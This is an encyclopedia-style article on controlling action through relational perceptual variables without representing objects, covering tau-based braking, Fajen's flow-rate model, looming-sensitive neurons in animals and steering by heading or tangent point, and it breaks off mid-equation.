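# Acting on features and relations without representing objects

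## What it means to act without representing objects

A person, animal, robot or trained network acts without representing objects when it controls its behaviour using quantities it measures in its sensory input, and has no internal state that stands for the particular things it is dealing with. Psychologists, roboticists and philosophers disagree about how much behaviour works this way.

Suppose a driver is closing at 20 metres per second on a stopped car 50 metres ahead. On one account, the driver's brain keeps a model of the scene that includes the car, its distance z and the closing speed v. Those two numbers determine the constant deceleration that would stop the driver exactly at the bumper, v²/2z, which here is 4 metres per second squared, and the driver brakes to match. The rival account uses neither number. The car's image expands as the gap closes, and its size divided by its rate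 of expansion is a ratio called tau, here 2.5 seconds. The driver can judge from the change in tau over time whether the current braking is enough. The experiments in *Visual Control of Braking* test whether braking is controlled by optical expansion or by a deceleration computed from perceived distance, velocity or object size. Either kind of driver could stop in the same place, so a passenger couldn't tell which method the driver was using.

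### Features, relations, filled space and objects

There is a good deal of room between one ratio and a model with a car in it. Four levels are worth keeping apart.

The simplest agent responds to single features, meaning quantities that it measures directly from sensor input, such as an edge, an angle or an image speed. David Marr's *Vision* (1982) gives the example of a jumping spider whose retina has two diagonal strips arranged in a V. If the spider detects a red V on the back of whatever is in front of it, it has found a mate, and otherwise it may have found a meal.

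A relational variable combines several features, or a feature and its rate of change. Tau is one example, and *Information Is Where You Find It* (Warren, 2021) describes another in the weakly electric fish *Gnathonemus petersii*. The fish emits electric pulses and senses objects up to 12 centimetres away by the "shadow" they cast on the pattern of voltage across its skin. The shadow's width grows with the object's distance and size, and its peak strength depends on distance, size and material. Neither width nor peak strength alone gives the distance, but the shadow's steepest slope divided by its peak strength does. This ratio is inversely proportional to distance and, for most objects, does not vary with size, shape or material.

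An agent can also record which regions of space are occupied without recording what occupies them. Engineers call such a map an occupancy grid. A driver with only this map would know that something blocks the lane 50 metres ahead and could plan a path around it, but would not know whether the same thing occupied a different region a moment ago.

The agent needs an object representation for that, meaning an internal state that stands for one particular thing, keeps its properties together, distinguishes it from other things and persists when it is out of view. Some writers require more. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, the cognitive scientist Kirsh (1991) was concerned with concepts, which let a creature re-identify an individual, recognize a property that several things share and consider combinations that do not exist. A creature with the concept of red, for example, grasps that both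 apples and paint can be red. A program that follows numbered boxes through a video represents objects in the sense used here but falls well short of having concepts in Kirsh's sense.

The levels concern what an agent keeps track of, and other terms describe how it turns that into movement. In feedback control, the agent measures a quantity, compares it with a set value, acts to shrink the difference and measures again, as a thermostat does with temperature. A feedback controller is one kind of policy, which is any rule, programmed or learned, that maps an agent's input and memory to its actions. Researchers on steering and catching distinguish online control, in which current sensor information drives the action, from model-based control, in which an internal model estimates or predicts the state of the world. *Humans Use Predictive Gaze Strategies to Target Waypoints for Steering* adds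 that the internal model is useful when the stimulus is temporarily absent and the agent has to predict. Hybrids of the two also exist.

Control can be model-based without representing objects, and an agent that represents objects can still use online control. For example, a robot that updates and consults an occupancy grid is using a model that contains no objects. A driver may recognise the car ahead and remember its number plate, but still use tau to control the pedal.

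### Gibson, Marr and Brooks

The case for doing without an internal picture of the world owes most to the American psychologist James J. Gibson (1904–1979). Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018), in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, trace his thinking from studies of driving in the 1930s, through wartime work on aviation, to ecological psychology, the school he founded with Eleanor Gibson. The school treats perceiving and acting as parts of one activity, and rejects explaining either by inference or internal representation. It mainly opposes a premise found in most textbooks, that infinitely many scenes could produce the same image, so the viewer must use prior knowledge to interpret it. Gibson thought this circular, because it explains knowledge of the world by assuming that the viewer already has some. His alternative, which Warren calls the information hypothesis,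 holds that for every property an animal can perceive, some pattern in the stimulation, however complex, specifies that property.

Gibson's followers like to argue from simple animals. Darwin found that earthworms adjust their behaviour in subtle ways to the conditions around them. Favela and Chemero (2016), in *An Ecological Account of Visual "Illusions"*, consider a worm plugging its burrow with a leaf. They find it implausible that the worm represents the leaf, retrieves stored facts about the size and pliability of leaves, and infers that this one would make a good plug. They hold that the worm perceives the leaf's affordances, or opportunities for action, without ever identifying leaves as such. The argument is persuasive for worms but much less so for drivers, whose brains demonstrably can identify cars.

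Marr, by contrast, took vision to be a process that turns images into a description useful to the viewer, and he thought its main job in people was to derive a representation of shape. In his account, vision first represents properties of the two-dimensional image, then the visible surfaces as they lie from the viewer's standpoint, and finally the object's three-dimensional shape, independent of viewpoint. A lecture by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington had impressed him. Her patients with damage to the right parietal lobe could recognise a water pail from the side but vehemently denied that the same pail seen from above was a pail. Patients with damage on the left often could not name an object or state its purpose, yet could show that they had grasped its shape, even from an odd angle. Marr concluded that vision alone can deliver the shape of an object that the viewer does not recognise.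 The patients are good evidence that people have such descriptions, but they do not show whether anyone uses them while braking. In *Does this computational theory solve the right problem?*, Warren (2012), himself a Gibsonian, judged that Marr's programme failed as a model of human vision, but credited Marr with taking much of his starting point from Gibson.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks brought the dispute into artificial intelligence with his paper "Intelligence without representation" (1991). Brooks built robots out of simple skills such as wandering and avoiding obstacles, each with its own narrow sensing. The robots sensed the world as they needed to, where other robots stored information about it in memory. In a reply the same year, Kirsh took Brooks's challenge to be that 97 per cent of human activity might run without concepts. He also pointed out that the robots contained many wires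 whose signals vary with edges and other features of the surroundings. If a signal represents whatever it varies with, Brooks's robots represent many features of their surroundings.

Brooks opposed only some kinds of representation, and *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history that borrows his title, reproduces his complaint that critics took him to reject all of them. He rejected explicit representations of goals and the schemes of traditional AI, which used an objective model of individual entities "tracked and identified over time". He allowed that a robot might hold partial models of the world. What he opposed is therefore close to object representation as defined here.

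### The argument for minimal perception

Stripped of its history, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The task requires the agent to keep one quantity at or near a set value.
2. The agent can measure that quantity in its present input.
3. A feedback controller that receives the measurement can hold the quantity at the set value.
4. Therefore nothing in the task requires the agent to represent the object.

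The conclusion follows if the premises hold, and whether they hold depends heavily on what one counts as part of the task. Once the driver has begun to brake for the car, a single quantity, tau, may well be enough. Deciding whether to brake at all is a different task, and tau doesn't settle it, because it is the same for a plastic bag and a boulder that will arrive at the same moment. Brooks's approach assumes that behaviour divides into separate skills with separate sensing requirements. On Kirsh's reading, the hardest problems then lie in coordination, in deciding which skill to use at a given moment.

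The claim that the quantity is there to measure is empirical, and Gibson's hypothesis does not guarantee it. Warren notes that the hypothesis covers properties that animals perceive successfully and does not imply that every property has a specifying pattern. The relation must also be reliable in the agent's environment. Warren recalls a student project in which Michael Kalish trained a small network to catch a ball while varying the correlation between the network's visual input and where the ball would arrive. The number of learning trials began to drop once the correlation passed 0.90 and fell sharply beyond 0.95. One old student project is weak evidence, but it suggests that a learner settles quickly on a variable that is almost always right.

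Marr had a sharper complaint about Gibson's claim that the rigidity of a moving object is "specified" in the light: "Yes, to be sure, but how?" Finding an invariant relation in a changing image is itself an information-processing problem, and Marr thought it was far harder than Gibson supposed. To measure how fast the car's image is growing, the driver's visual system must first separate the growing patch from the road and the hedges. Separating the patch does not by itself require representing an object. A housefly can pick out a small patch that moves relative to its background, and nobody thinks the fly keeps track of what the patch is. But a control rule with a single variable may depend on a lot of visual processing that the rule leaves out.

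Finally, the controller needs continuous measurement. If the driver glances at the mirror, or a lorry pulls across, the driver can't measure the ratio until the view returns. A person can hold the pedal steady for half a second with little harm. Longer gaps require some form of memory, though what would have to be remembered is a further question.

### Not needed, not used, no help

Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that the task does not require object representations. It does not show that the agent doesn't use them or that it would gain nothing from having them, though people on both sides draw these stronger conclusions.

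Whether an agent uses object representations is a fact about that agent. Ibáñez-Gijón, Díaz and colleagues (2013), in *On the Ecological Approach to Information and Control for Roboticists*, defend Gibson's approach but concede that a symbolic system could behave indistinguishably from one without symbols. They prefer the simpler explanation because they consider it misleading to include more components than the behaviour requires. That is sound advice for someone designing a robot, who has to build each component. It is less useful for explaining a human driver, who can already recognise cars and may use that ability when braking simply because it is available.

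Marr's discussion of numerals is more useful than his writing on objects for judging whether it helps an agent to represent objects. Roman, Arabic and binary numerals can all express thirty-seven. Arabic notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. Each notation makes some information explicit and leaves the rest harder to recover. People can multiply without Arabic numerals, but it is easier with them. Kirsh allows for the same possibility when he writes that concepts are either necessary for certain kinds of perception, learning and control or make them computationally simpler. An agent that could brake well by tau might still learn faster, or cope better with a new situation, if it represented the scene as separate objects. It might also do worse. Brooks held that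 building and matching such descriptions is slow and fragile, and that they often get in the way.

### Why a description of the behaviour is not enough

An observer who says that an agent "avoids the wall" is using the observer's own concept of a wall. The description is true of any agent that turns away in time, whatever happens inside it. Kirsh imagines a robot that collects drink cans, whose hand starts moving as soon as the robot senses a halt in the optic flow (the pattern of image motion that movement produces) together with a streak of red. Anyone watching would say that the robot saw the can, although its hand was responding to that combination of features.

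The housefly is the best-understood example. When the fly's visual field expands fast enough, the fly lands toward the centre of the expansion, turning upside down if the centre lies overhead, and power to the wings cuts out when its feet touch. Its steering in pursuit follows a signal that Marr, drawing on the work of Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio, writes as

R = D(ψ) − r(ψ)ψ̇

where ψ is the direction of a small moving patch in the fly's visual field and ψ̇ is its angular velocity. The term D keeps the patch centred, and r is roughly constant. An observer who reports that flies chase other flies will usually be right, because the built-in values suit another fly a few inches away. The same rule sends the fly after a falling leaf, or an elephant a hundred yards off. Marr thought it extremely unlikely that the fly has any explicit representation of the world around it, even of a surface.

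The fly's error with the elephant reveals which variable it responds to, and experimenters look for errors of this kind. One method is to replace an object with another that leaves the suspected variable unchanged. For the electric fish, a perfect metal sphere at 3 centimetres produces the same slope-to-strength ratio as a cube at 4.5 centimetres. Warren reports that fish trained to swim to the nearer of two objects misjudged the sphere's distance by the predicted 1.5 centimetres.

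Another method moves the variable while the thing stays put. Warren and Suzanne Whang asked people whether they could walk straight through a gap. The width of a gap G relative to the viewer's eye height E is available in the image as

G/E = 2 tan β / tan α

where β is half the visual angle of the gap and α is the angle from the horizon down to its base. The experimenters secretly raised the floor around the gap, which made α smaller and so the specified width larger, and people accepted narrower gaps. Measured against the eye height that the false floor implied, the dividing line fell at 0.29, against 0.28 with the ordinary floor. That is strong evidence about which information people rely on. It does not settle what they do with it, because someone who used the same ratio to build a detailed inner model of the doorway would make the same mistake.

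Hiding an object comes closer to testing whether an agent represents it. In *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target*, Zhao (2015) had people walk to intercept a target that changed speed. They adapted their heading when they could see the target but turned by a constant angle when it was occluded, which Zhao took as a sign that they had no internal model of its motion. *A moving observer in a three-dimensional world*, however, treats an animal's ability to retrieve an object that is out of view as clear evidence of representation. The two conclusions are compatible because interception and retrieval make different demands. Retrieval alone may show only that the agent remembers a place. To test whether the agent was tracking a particular object, an experimenter can swap the hidden object for another and see whether the agent treats the replacement as new.

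When behaviour leaves several candidates standing, researchers can measure the agent's internal states, or alter them and see whether the behaviour changes too.

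## Braking from the expansion of an image

Braking is among the most fully worked-out examples of control by a relational variable. In 1976 the psychologist David Lee proposed that a driver could use the expansion of the image of an obstacle ahead to notice a collision course, decide when to brake and judge whether the braking was hard enough. The mathematics is sound, but later experiments have supported some parts of the proposal much better than others.

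### Why the size of the object cancels

Let the stopped car have width w. From distance z its image spans an angle θ of about w/z radians, and as the driver closes at speed v the angle grows at a rate θ̇ of about wv/z². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives tau:

τ = θ/θ̇ ≈ (w/z) / (wv/z²) = z/v

An object's width cancels when its angular size is divided by the rate at which that size grows. At a distance of 50 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, a car 1.8 metres wide spans 0.036 radians and grows by 0.0144 radians per second. A lorry 2.5 metres wide spans 0.05 radians and grows by 0.02 radians per second. Tau is 2.5 seconds for both. Approximating tau as z/v is very accurate at that range but less accurate close up. At 2 metres, tau for the car is about 13 per cent larger than z/v.

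Size still affects how soon an eye can pick up the expansion. *Unifying Time to Contact Estimation and Collision Avoidance across Species* attaches a condition to the claim that tau is largely independent of size, which is that the angle and its growth rate are free of noise. Eclipse's *Tau Theory*, the documentation for a simulated driver, gives a formula for the limit. If the eye cannot detect expansion slower than some rate γ, the largest tau that the driver can perceive is

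τ_max = √(w/vγ)

The image of a small object expands too slowly to see from far off, while the expansion of an object four times as wide becomes visible at twice the tau. A driver who relied on tau alone could therefore still brake later for small objects, which complicates any experiment that looks for effects of size.

### Why the critical value is −0.5

Tau-dot, the rate at which tau changes, depends on how hard the driver is braking. With deceleration d, the distance falls at rate v and the speed falls at rate d, so differentiating z/v gives

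τ̇ = (−v² + zd)/v² = −1 + zd/v²

Without braking, d is zero and tau-dot is −1, so the time to contact shrinks by one second every second. The ideal deceleration, which stops the driver exactly at the bumper, is v²/2z. When d has this value, the second term is one half and tau-dot is −0.5. Tau-dot then stays at −0.5 for the rest of the approach, because v² remains equal to 2dz under that constant deceleration. For any deceleration, tau-dot is −1 plus half the ratio of the actual deceleration to the ideal one. A driver who can perceive tau-dot therefore knows how adequate the braking is without knowing any distance or speed.

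The driver at 50 metres needs to brake at 4 metres per second squared to stop in time. Braking at 3 gives a tau-dot of −0.625, and a driver who kept the pedal there would hit the car at 10 metres per second. Braking at 5 gives a tau-dot of −0.375, and the driver would stop after 40 metres, 10 metres short of the car.

The driver could also adjust the pedal to hold tau-dot constant. *Visual Control of Velocity of Approach by Pigeons When Landing* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 1993) compares the two policies. Its tau-dot has the opposite sign from the one in the table below, which uses the more common convention.

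| Tau-dot now | If the driver keeps the braking constant | If the driver keeps tau-dot constant |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Collision at full speed | Collision at full speed |
| Between −1 and −0.5 | Collision | Braking has to get ever harder; once it reaches its maximum, a slowed collision |
| −0.5 | Stop at the target | Stop at the target, with constant braking |
| Between −0.5 and 0 | Stop short | Stop at the target, with braking that eases off |

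A driver who started braking at 5 metres per second squared and held tau-dot at −0.375 would ease off to about 4.2 by the halfway point and stop at the bumper. Lee's original analysis of test drivers gave a tau-dot value in this range, −0.425.

### Tests with drivers and pigeons

In *Visual Control of Braking*, Yilmaz and Warren tested Lee's rule. People watched a simulated approach to an object and worked a brake. In some displays the object stood on a ground surface, which provides information about speed and distance, and in others it appeared alone. Tau-dot averaged −0.51. People still braked well without the ground.

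An average tau-dot of −0.5 does not prove that drivers use tau-dot to control braking, because a driver who worked out the ideal deceleration from distance and speed, and then held the pedal there, would produce the same value. Bian and Andersen, in *The Effect of Aging and Ground Texture on the Control of Braking*, accept this ambiguity for their own younger drivers. They had 12 students and 12 people with a mean age of 72 brake for stop signs in a simulator, and sorted tau-dot into ten equal ranges. The students spent more of their braking time around −0.5 than in any other range, but that was only 15.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected from an even spread. The older drivers peaked at −0.4. They stopped 2.9 metres from the signs on average, compared with 1.0 for the students, and crashed on 3 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the students. Both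 groups crashed more often when the ground had no texture, but texture had no significant effect on the distribution of tau-dot, so something besides tau-dot must have made the difference.

Landing birds offer a cleaner test, because a bird that wants to grip a perch has no reason to aim for a tau-dot of −0.5. Its speed would fall in a straight line over time if it held its deceleration constant, but only tau would do so if it held tau-dot constant at another value. Lee and colleagues analysed films of pigeons flying 3.3 metres to a perch. In normal flights, a straight line accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in tau and 89 per cent in speed. The slope of tau averaged −0.775, in the range where braking hardens towards the end and the bird touches down still moving. With one eye covered, the slope averaged −0.792, so the pigeons did not need binocular vision.

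An earlier analysis of the same films concluded that distance, not tau, determines when a pigeon extends its feet in normal flight. That analysis used measurements from the bird's eye, but a pigeon's head bobs as it lands. When Lee and colleagues measured from the breast and allowed for the position of the feet, the birds seemed to extend their feet at a tau of about 150 milliseconds. The correction is reasonable, but the conclusion deserves some caution because it depends on which part of the bird one tracks.

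Whether people can perceive tau-dot at all is a further question. In terms of the image,

τ̇ = 1 − θθ̈/θ̇²

where θ̈ is the acceleration of the expansion. Hosking, Davey and Kaiser (2013), in *Visual cues for manual control of headway*, cite several studies that cast doubt on people's sensitivity to image acceleration. Against this, Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched simulated approaches with tau-dot held constant and no information about distance, speed or deceleration. They could still tell which approaches would end in a hard collision and which in a soft one. People can apparently perceive tau-dot, or something closely tied to it, when nothing else is on offer.

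Ordinary driving offers much information besides the expansion of the image. Rock and Harris (2006), in *Tau as a potential control variable for visually guided braking*, found that performance in a series of braking simulations was broadly compatible with Lee's rule. But conditions that should have made tau easier to estimate did not improve performance, and removing the ground made it worse. Rock, Greville-Harris and Yates, in *A Test of the Tau-Dot Hypothesis of Braking Control*, then asked drivers in instrumented cars to stop as close as possible to a target, from different speeds and times to contact. They compared tau-dot with a strategy in which the driver estimates the ideal deceleration directly, and found little support for tau-dot. This is probably the most damaging result for Lee's rule, since the drivers were braking real cars on a real road.

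That doesn't mean that drivers work out the deceleration from an accurate distance. *Measuring drivers' visual information needs during braking* describes a simulator study in which the screen went blank at the start of half the braking trials. When the stopping point was six seconds away or more, drivers who had lost the view stopped too early and at variable positions. When asked to estimate distances, they underestimated them by 70 per cent. Drivers who relied on those estimates to brake would need to make a lot of corrections along the way.

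### When to start, and whether the brakes suffice

Brett Fajen objects that a driver cannot tell from tau-dot whether the car can still stop in time. Until the driver brakes, the car's speed is constant and tau-dot is −1 at every distance, but the deceleration needed to stop rises from 4 metres per second squared at 50 metres to 10 at 20 metres. If 10 is the most the brakes can produce, which is plausible, a driver who starts braking any later cannot stop in time. Once braking has begun, the driver can tell from tau-dot that the present deceleration is too weak, but not whether the car can brake hard enough.

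Drivers could start braking when tau itself reaches a set value. In the simulator study *Using Perceptual Boundaries to Control Braking Actions* (2004), people drove from a standstill to a comfortable stop in front of an obstacle, and the points at which they released the accelerator and began to brake fitted a constant tau. But a driver who always starts at the same tau must brake harder at higher speeds. The distance z equals the speed v times τ, so the ideal deceleration, v²/2z, equals v/2τ. Starting at a tau of 2.5 seconds therefore requires a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared at 20 metres per second, and 8 at 40.

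*Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control* (Bingham, 2021) uses tau in another way to determine when braking starts. The driver keeps the ratio of tau-dot to tau constant, so that tau falls quickly at first and slowly near the target. Before braking, tau-dot is −1, so the ratio is −1/τ, and the driver begins to brake when it reaches the chosen value. A driver who chose −0.4 per second would start at a tau of 2.5 seconds. In the running example, the braking would build from zero to a peak of about 6.7 metres per second squared, some 10 metres from the car, and then fade. Bingham reports that braking under this rule recovers by itself if the brakes briefly fall short of the required deceleration. But the peak is proportional to the starting speed, and at 40 metres per second the same ratio would require 13.4 metres per second squared. Bingham has the driver calibrate the ratio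 to the strength of the brakes, but these figures suggest that the driver would also have to adjust it for speed.

Fajen's solution is a variable with speed built in. As a driver moves, the texture of the ground streams past at a rate proportional to v/h, where h is the height of the driver's eye. Researchers call this the global optic flow rate. Multiplying it by θ̇/θ, which is 1/τ, gives

(v/h) × (θ̇/θ) ≈ v²/hz

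This is the ideal deceleration multiplied by 2/h. A seated driver's eye height, h, hardly changes, so the product stays nearly proportional to the ideal deceleration at any speed and for an object of any size. A driver with experience of a particular car can learn which value corresponds to full braking.

Fajen also changed the driver's goal. Instead of correcting towards a set value, as in Lee's model, the driver keeps the ideal deceleration anywhere between zero and the most the brakes can deliver, normally with a margin for comfort. Fajen calls this affordance-based control, because the driver monitors whether stopping is still possible. Bingham objects that the model does not predict any specific course of braking, and this does make it harder to refute than Lee's.

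There is good evidence that the ground plays a role in braking. In *Calibration, information, and control strategies for braking to avoid a collision*, Fajen (2005) varied the simulated eye height and the size of the ground texture while people braked for an object. Lowering the eye makes the ground flow faster, and shrinking the texture makes more edges go by each second. Although neither change alters tau-dot, both affected when people began to brake, how much they adjusted the brake and where they stopped. Flow rate had the stronger effect.

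The driver can't use any of these rules to work out which expanding things to brake for. Cutting, Vishton and Braren (1995), in *How we avoid collisions*, point out that research in Lee's tradition has measured when a collision will occur, not whether it will. A lamp post at the roadside also expands, though the driver will pass it safely. To tell it from a stopped car, the driver needs information about direction.

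### Practice changes the variable

Three years later Fajen studied the effect of practice. Twenty-four students, all with at least a year's driving experience, watched simulated approaches to a row of three stop signs and braked with a joystick. The signs came in five sizes, from 0.165 to 0.615 metres in radius, and the starting speeds were 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 metres per second. Only half the students saw a textured ground. The students braked normally in three of the eleven blocks of 25 trials. In the other eight, they had to trigger a fixed deceleration of 10 metres per second squared at the last possible moment.

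Fajen could infer which variable the students were using from how sign size and speed affected their braking. Someone who uses only the rate of expansion θ̇ will brake too early for large signs and at low speeds. Someone who uses θ̇/θ will be unaffected by size but will still brake too early at low speeds. Someone who uses the product of θ̇/θ and ground flow rate will make neither error, and someone who uses tau-dot shouldn't either.

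The size of the sign had little effect on braking. In emergency braking, it had no reliable effect on students who could see the ground. Those who could not see the ground at first braked slightly early for large signs, but stopped doing so with practice. In normal braking, both groups started later for small signs, even after practice. Fajen attributes this to the slow expansion of small signs at a distance, which is again the visibility limit. When the ground was visible, the size of the first brake adjustment did not vary with the size of the sign, which supports his explanation.

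The effect of speed was much larger. Students braked too early when the approach was slow. This bias shrank with practice, without disappearing, when they could see the ground. It was stronger when the ground was not visible, and did not change significantly. Their final stopping positions followed the same pattern. A second experiment, with 20 new students and only normal braking, gave similar results, although the change in when they began to brake narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06).

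So the novices behaved roughly as if they were using θ̇/θ, the inverse of tau. To such a driver, a target 20 metres away approached at 10 metres per second looks as urgent as one 10 metres away approached at 5, though the first requires a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and the second 1.25. The practised students had begun to take ground flow into account, but too weakly. They had less than an hour of practice, and Fajen does not know whether more would have removed the bias.

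These results count against the idea that everyone brakes by tau-dot at every level of skill. They don't undermine the larger claim about relational variables, since θ̇/θ and Fajen's product are both relations that a driver can measure without representing the sign as an object. Evidence that drivers use knowledge of what the thing is would challenge that claim more seriously. George Andersen and colleagues had proposed that drivers estimate distance from an object's familiar size, which requires them to recognise the kind of object. Their proposal predicts that size affects braking, but Fajen found few such effects.

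Hosking and colleagues cite other experiments, including some by Patricia DeLucia, in which the size of an approaching object biased people's braking and their judgements of time to collision when its true size was ambiguous. They also cite evidence that prior knowledge of an object's size affects when people start an interception. In their own experiment, 12 people used a joystick to follow a sphere 1.2 or 2.4 metres across that sped up and slowed down unpredictably. The size of the sphere, the speed and the ground texture all affected how far behind people stayed. The analysis suggested that people used their own speed to set the gap they wanted, then maintained it using mainly the sphere's visual angle and the rate at which that angle changed. Knowledge about objects can therefore affect the choice of a safe gap or the timing of a catch, even if moment-to-moment corrections depend on the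 image.

### Does the ratio need an outline?

The θ in tau is usually the angle that an object spans. If the visual system must separate the car's image from the road to measure this angle, one may object that the driver has to represent the car as an object before getting tau.

But any patch of the surface can be used. Two scratches on the car's boot, a distance s apart, span an angle s/z and separate at a rate sv/z², so dividing the angle by the rate again gives z/v. Bingham notes that one can also divide a single point's distance from the centre of the outward flow by the point's speed. Lee and colleagues think a landing pigeon may use the angular gap between its foot and the perch, which is not the outline of anything. *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* explains that a nervous system can register expansion by combining the signals of several local motion detectors, each with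 a suitable preferred direction and position in the visual field.

The reply is correct, but the driver's visual system still has to pick out regions that expand together. Suppose the stopped car 50 metres ahead fills half of a patch and a van 20 metres ahead fills the other half. Their relative rates of expansion are 0.4 and 1.0 per second. The average, 0.7, gives a tau of 1.4 seconds, which is not the time to contact with either vehicle. Wide regions also work better than narrow ones. Scratches 10 centimetres apart on the car separate at 0.0008 radians per second, eighteen times more slowly than the car's edges, so the outline gives a much stronger signal, although it isn't required.

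Locusts have a large visual neuron, the LGMD (lobula giant movement detector), that does some of this grouping. It fires as something looms. *Biophysics of object segmentation in a collision-detecting neuron* broke an expanding dark shape into blocks the size of a single photoreceptor's receptive field, then displaced the blocks at random by varying amounts. Both the neuron's firing and the insect's escape behaviour depended strongly on how coherent the shape remained. A follow-up, *Contrast polarity-specific mapping improves efficiency of neuronal computation for collision detection*, describes the computation as akin to object segmentation. It also repeated the test with white shapes and found that scrambling them did not change the neuron's peak firing rate.

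A neuron that responds to whether the dark parts of an image stay together as they spread does more than measure one feature, but it falls well short of representing an object. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the neuron distinguishes one dark shape from another or keeps track of a shape that has gone out of view. Detecting expansion requires grouping, but a simple kind can be enough.

### Neurons that respond to approach

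Recordings from pigeons show that brains compute quantities much like those in Lee's theory. Sun and Frost (1998), in *Computation of Different Optical-Variables of Looming Objects in Pigeon Nucleus Rotundus Neurons*, found three groups of neurons that respond to objects on a direct collision course with the bird. One group signals tau, another signals the plain rate of expansion, called rho, and the third signals a variable called eta, which probably serves as an early warning of large objects. Xiao (2009) describes tau and eta neurons in another area, the entopallium. Tau neurons there begin to respond at a roughly constant time before contact, while eta neurons begin at a time that varies with the object's diameter and speed.

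Pigeons probably do not use their tau neurons to control braking when they land. None of the neurons that Sun and Frost studied responded when the display simulated the bird's own approach to a stationary object, as happens in landing. Xiao likewise reports that motion of the whole visual field does not excite neurons in the entopallium. The tau neurons seem to serve as a warning of objects moving toward the bird.

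The locust's alarm appears to use a threshold on angular size. Gabbiani (2004) describes the LGMD as computing this threshold by multiplication, and *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks* traces the neuron's known responses to a product of the image's expansion rate and a term for its size. A simple function shows how such a product can work:

η = θ̇e^(−αθ)

where α is a constant. As an object approaches at constant speed, θ̇ rises and drives η up, until the growing angle θ in the exponent drags it down again. The peak comes when tan(θ/2) equals 1/α, whatever the object's speed or width. With a threshold of 20 degrees, an object 10 centimetres across would trigger the peak at 28 centimetres and one a metre across at 2.8 metres. The large object sets off the alarm sooner if both approach at the same speed, which is useful to an insect whose larger visitors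 tend to be birds. It also means that the locust is not timing the contact in the way that tau would allow.

In fruit flies, researchers can switch cells on or off as well as record from them. *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* describes an experiment that silenced local motion detectors in tethered flies. The flies then neither extended their legs to land nor took evasive action when something loomed. Cells called LPLC2, further along the pathway, have branches that pick up edges moving outward from a centre. More than 200 LPLC2 cells converge on the giant fibres that trigger escape. According to *The Drosophila escape motor circuit shows differential vulnerability to aging*, LPLC2 cells supply information about size, and LC4 cells supply information about velocity. Together they account for 98.5 per cent of the giant fibre's direct connections from the visual lobe. Artificially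 activating LC4 is enough to make a fly escape.

The fly's circuit also shows that a crude detector can be useful. *Visual projection neurons in the Drosophila lobula link feature detection* examined two other cell types, associated with jumping and walking backwards. Both responded to an expanding dark disc but hardly at all to a bright one, although bright objects can also hit a fly. In *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions*, researchers built small networks that received only motion signals in four directions and trained them to detect objects on a collision course. Training produced two kinds of solution, one of which resembled LPLC2. The resemblance is partly due to the researchers having modelled the networks on the fly's anatomy, but the result shows that a network can learn to detect collisions from local motion without being given any outline.

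The fly evidence strongly suggests that some animals act on expansion through pathways with little room for a representation of the approaching object. It is much weaker evidence about human drivers. *Human subcortical pathways automatically detect collision trajectory without attention and awareness* reports a fast, automatic route in people. Objects on course to hit the viewer capture attention and constrict the pupils more than objects that will miss by a few centimetres, even when the viewer is unaware of the difference in direction. Such a route could make a driver flinch before recognising what is coming. But braking smoothly to a stop is a different task, which takes several seconds and gives the driver ample time to recognise the car ahead.

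## Steering from the direction of a point

In the simplest accounts of steering, a driver needs only the direction of one or two points in view, measured as an angle from the car's direction of travel. Researchers disagree about which points drivers use and how much drivers predict when they cannot see those points.

### The candidate signals

Gibson proposed in 1950 that people steer by optic flow. When someone walks in a straight line without turning their eyes or head, the image streams outward from a single spot, the focus of expansion, which lies in the direction of travel, called the heading. To reach a tree, the walker turns until the focus of expansion is on it. Eye movements shift the focus on the retina away from the true heading, but Li and Cheng (2011), in *Heading but not path or the tau-equalization strategy is used*, cite several studies in which people still judged their heading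 to within 2 degrees.

The walker could also ignore the flow and turn until the tree is straight ahead of the body. This works even before the first step, when there is no flow. Holding the tree at another fixed angle works too, although the walker then approaches along a spiral.

The two signals normally agree, so Li and Cheng built a display that separated them. Twelve people used a joystick to steer a simulated walk, at 2 metres per second, towards a post 25 metres away and 20 degrees off their initial course. The virtual camera always pointed at the post, so the post stayed at one place on the screen and its position there gave no clue to the walker's course. People turned quickly, correcting 90 per cent of the error within five seconds on 81 per cent of trials, and then walked nearly straight. They began to turn after 760 milliseconds when the ground had a dense texture and after 950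 when it had only scattered dots, as expected if they were using the flow. They did not hold a single curve that would have carried them to the post, or follow a scheme of Fajen's in which the angle and the distance to the post reach zero at the same moment.

People can evidently steer by heading when the target's direction isn't useful. Outside the laboratory, that direction is nearly always available, and Li and Cheng leave open whether people then steer by it instead.

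A bend offers no single target. Land and Lee reported in 1994 that drivers on real bends tend to look at the tangent point, where the inside edge of the road appears to reverse direction. Geometry makes this a good place to look. If the driver's path has radius R and the inside edge is a distance s to the side, the tangent point lies at an angle θ from the heading, where

cos θ = (R − s)/R

For small angles, this makes the curvature of the path, 1/R, roughly equal to θ²/(2s). On a path of radius 50 metres with the edge 1.5 metres away, θ is about 14 degrees. A driver who stays the same distance from the edge can therefore use this one angle to judge how sharp the bend is.

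The evidence on where drivers look is mixed. Li and Cheng cite road studies in which drivers steered more accurately and steadily when told to look at the tangent point. They also cite simulator studies in which drivers mostly looked at their own future path, one to two seconds ahead. In the first experiment of *Humans Use Predictive Gaze Strategies to Target Waypoints for Steering*, 15 people steered along a winding simulated path. Their eyes followed a patch of ground for about 0.4 seconds as it approached, then jumped to a new patch further on. The tangent point moves with the car, so looking at it would not produce this pattern. But the experimenters had deliberately left out prominent road edges, which made the tangent point a less obvious place to look.

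Drivers may also use more than one point. Land and Horwood hid parts of a simulated road in 1995. As Ueda, Sato and Kumada (2021), in *Model-Based Prediction of Operation Consequences When Driving a Car*, recount, hiding the near part made steering less accurate and hiding the distant part made it less smooth. Salvucci and Gray's two-point model of 2004 combines the two regions in one control law:

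φ̇ = a·θ̇_far + b·θ̇_near + c·θ_near

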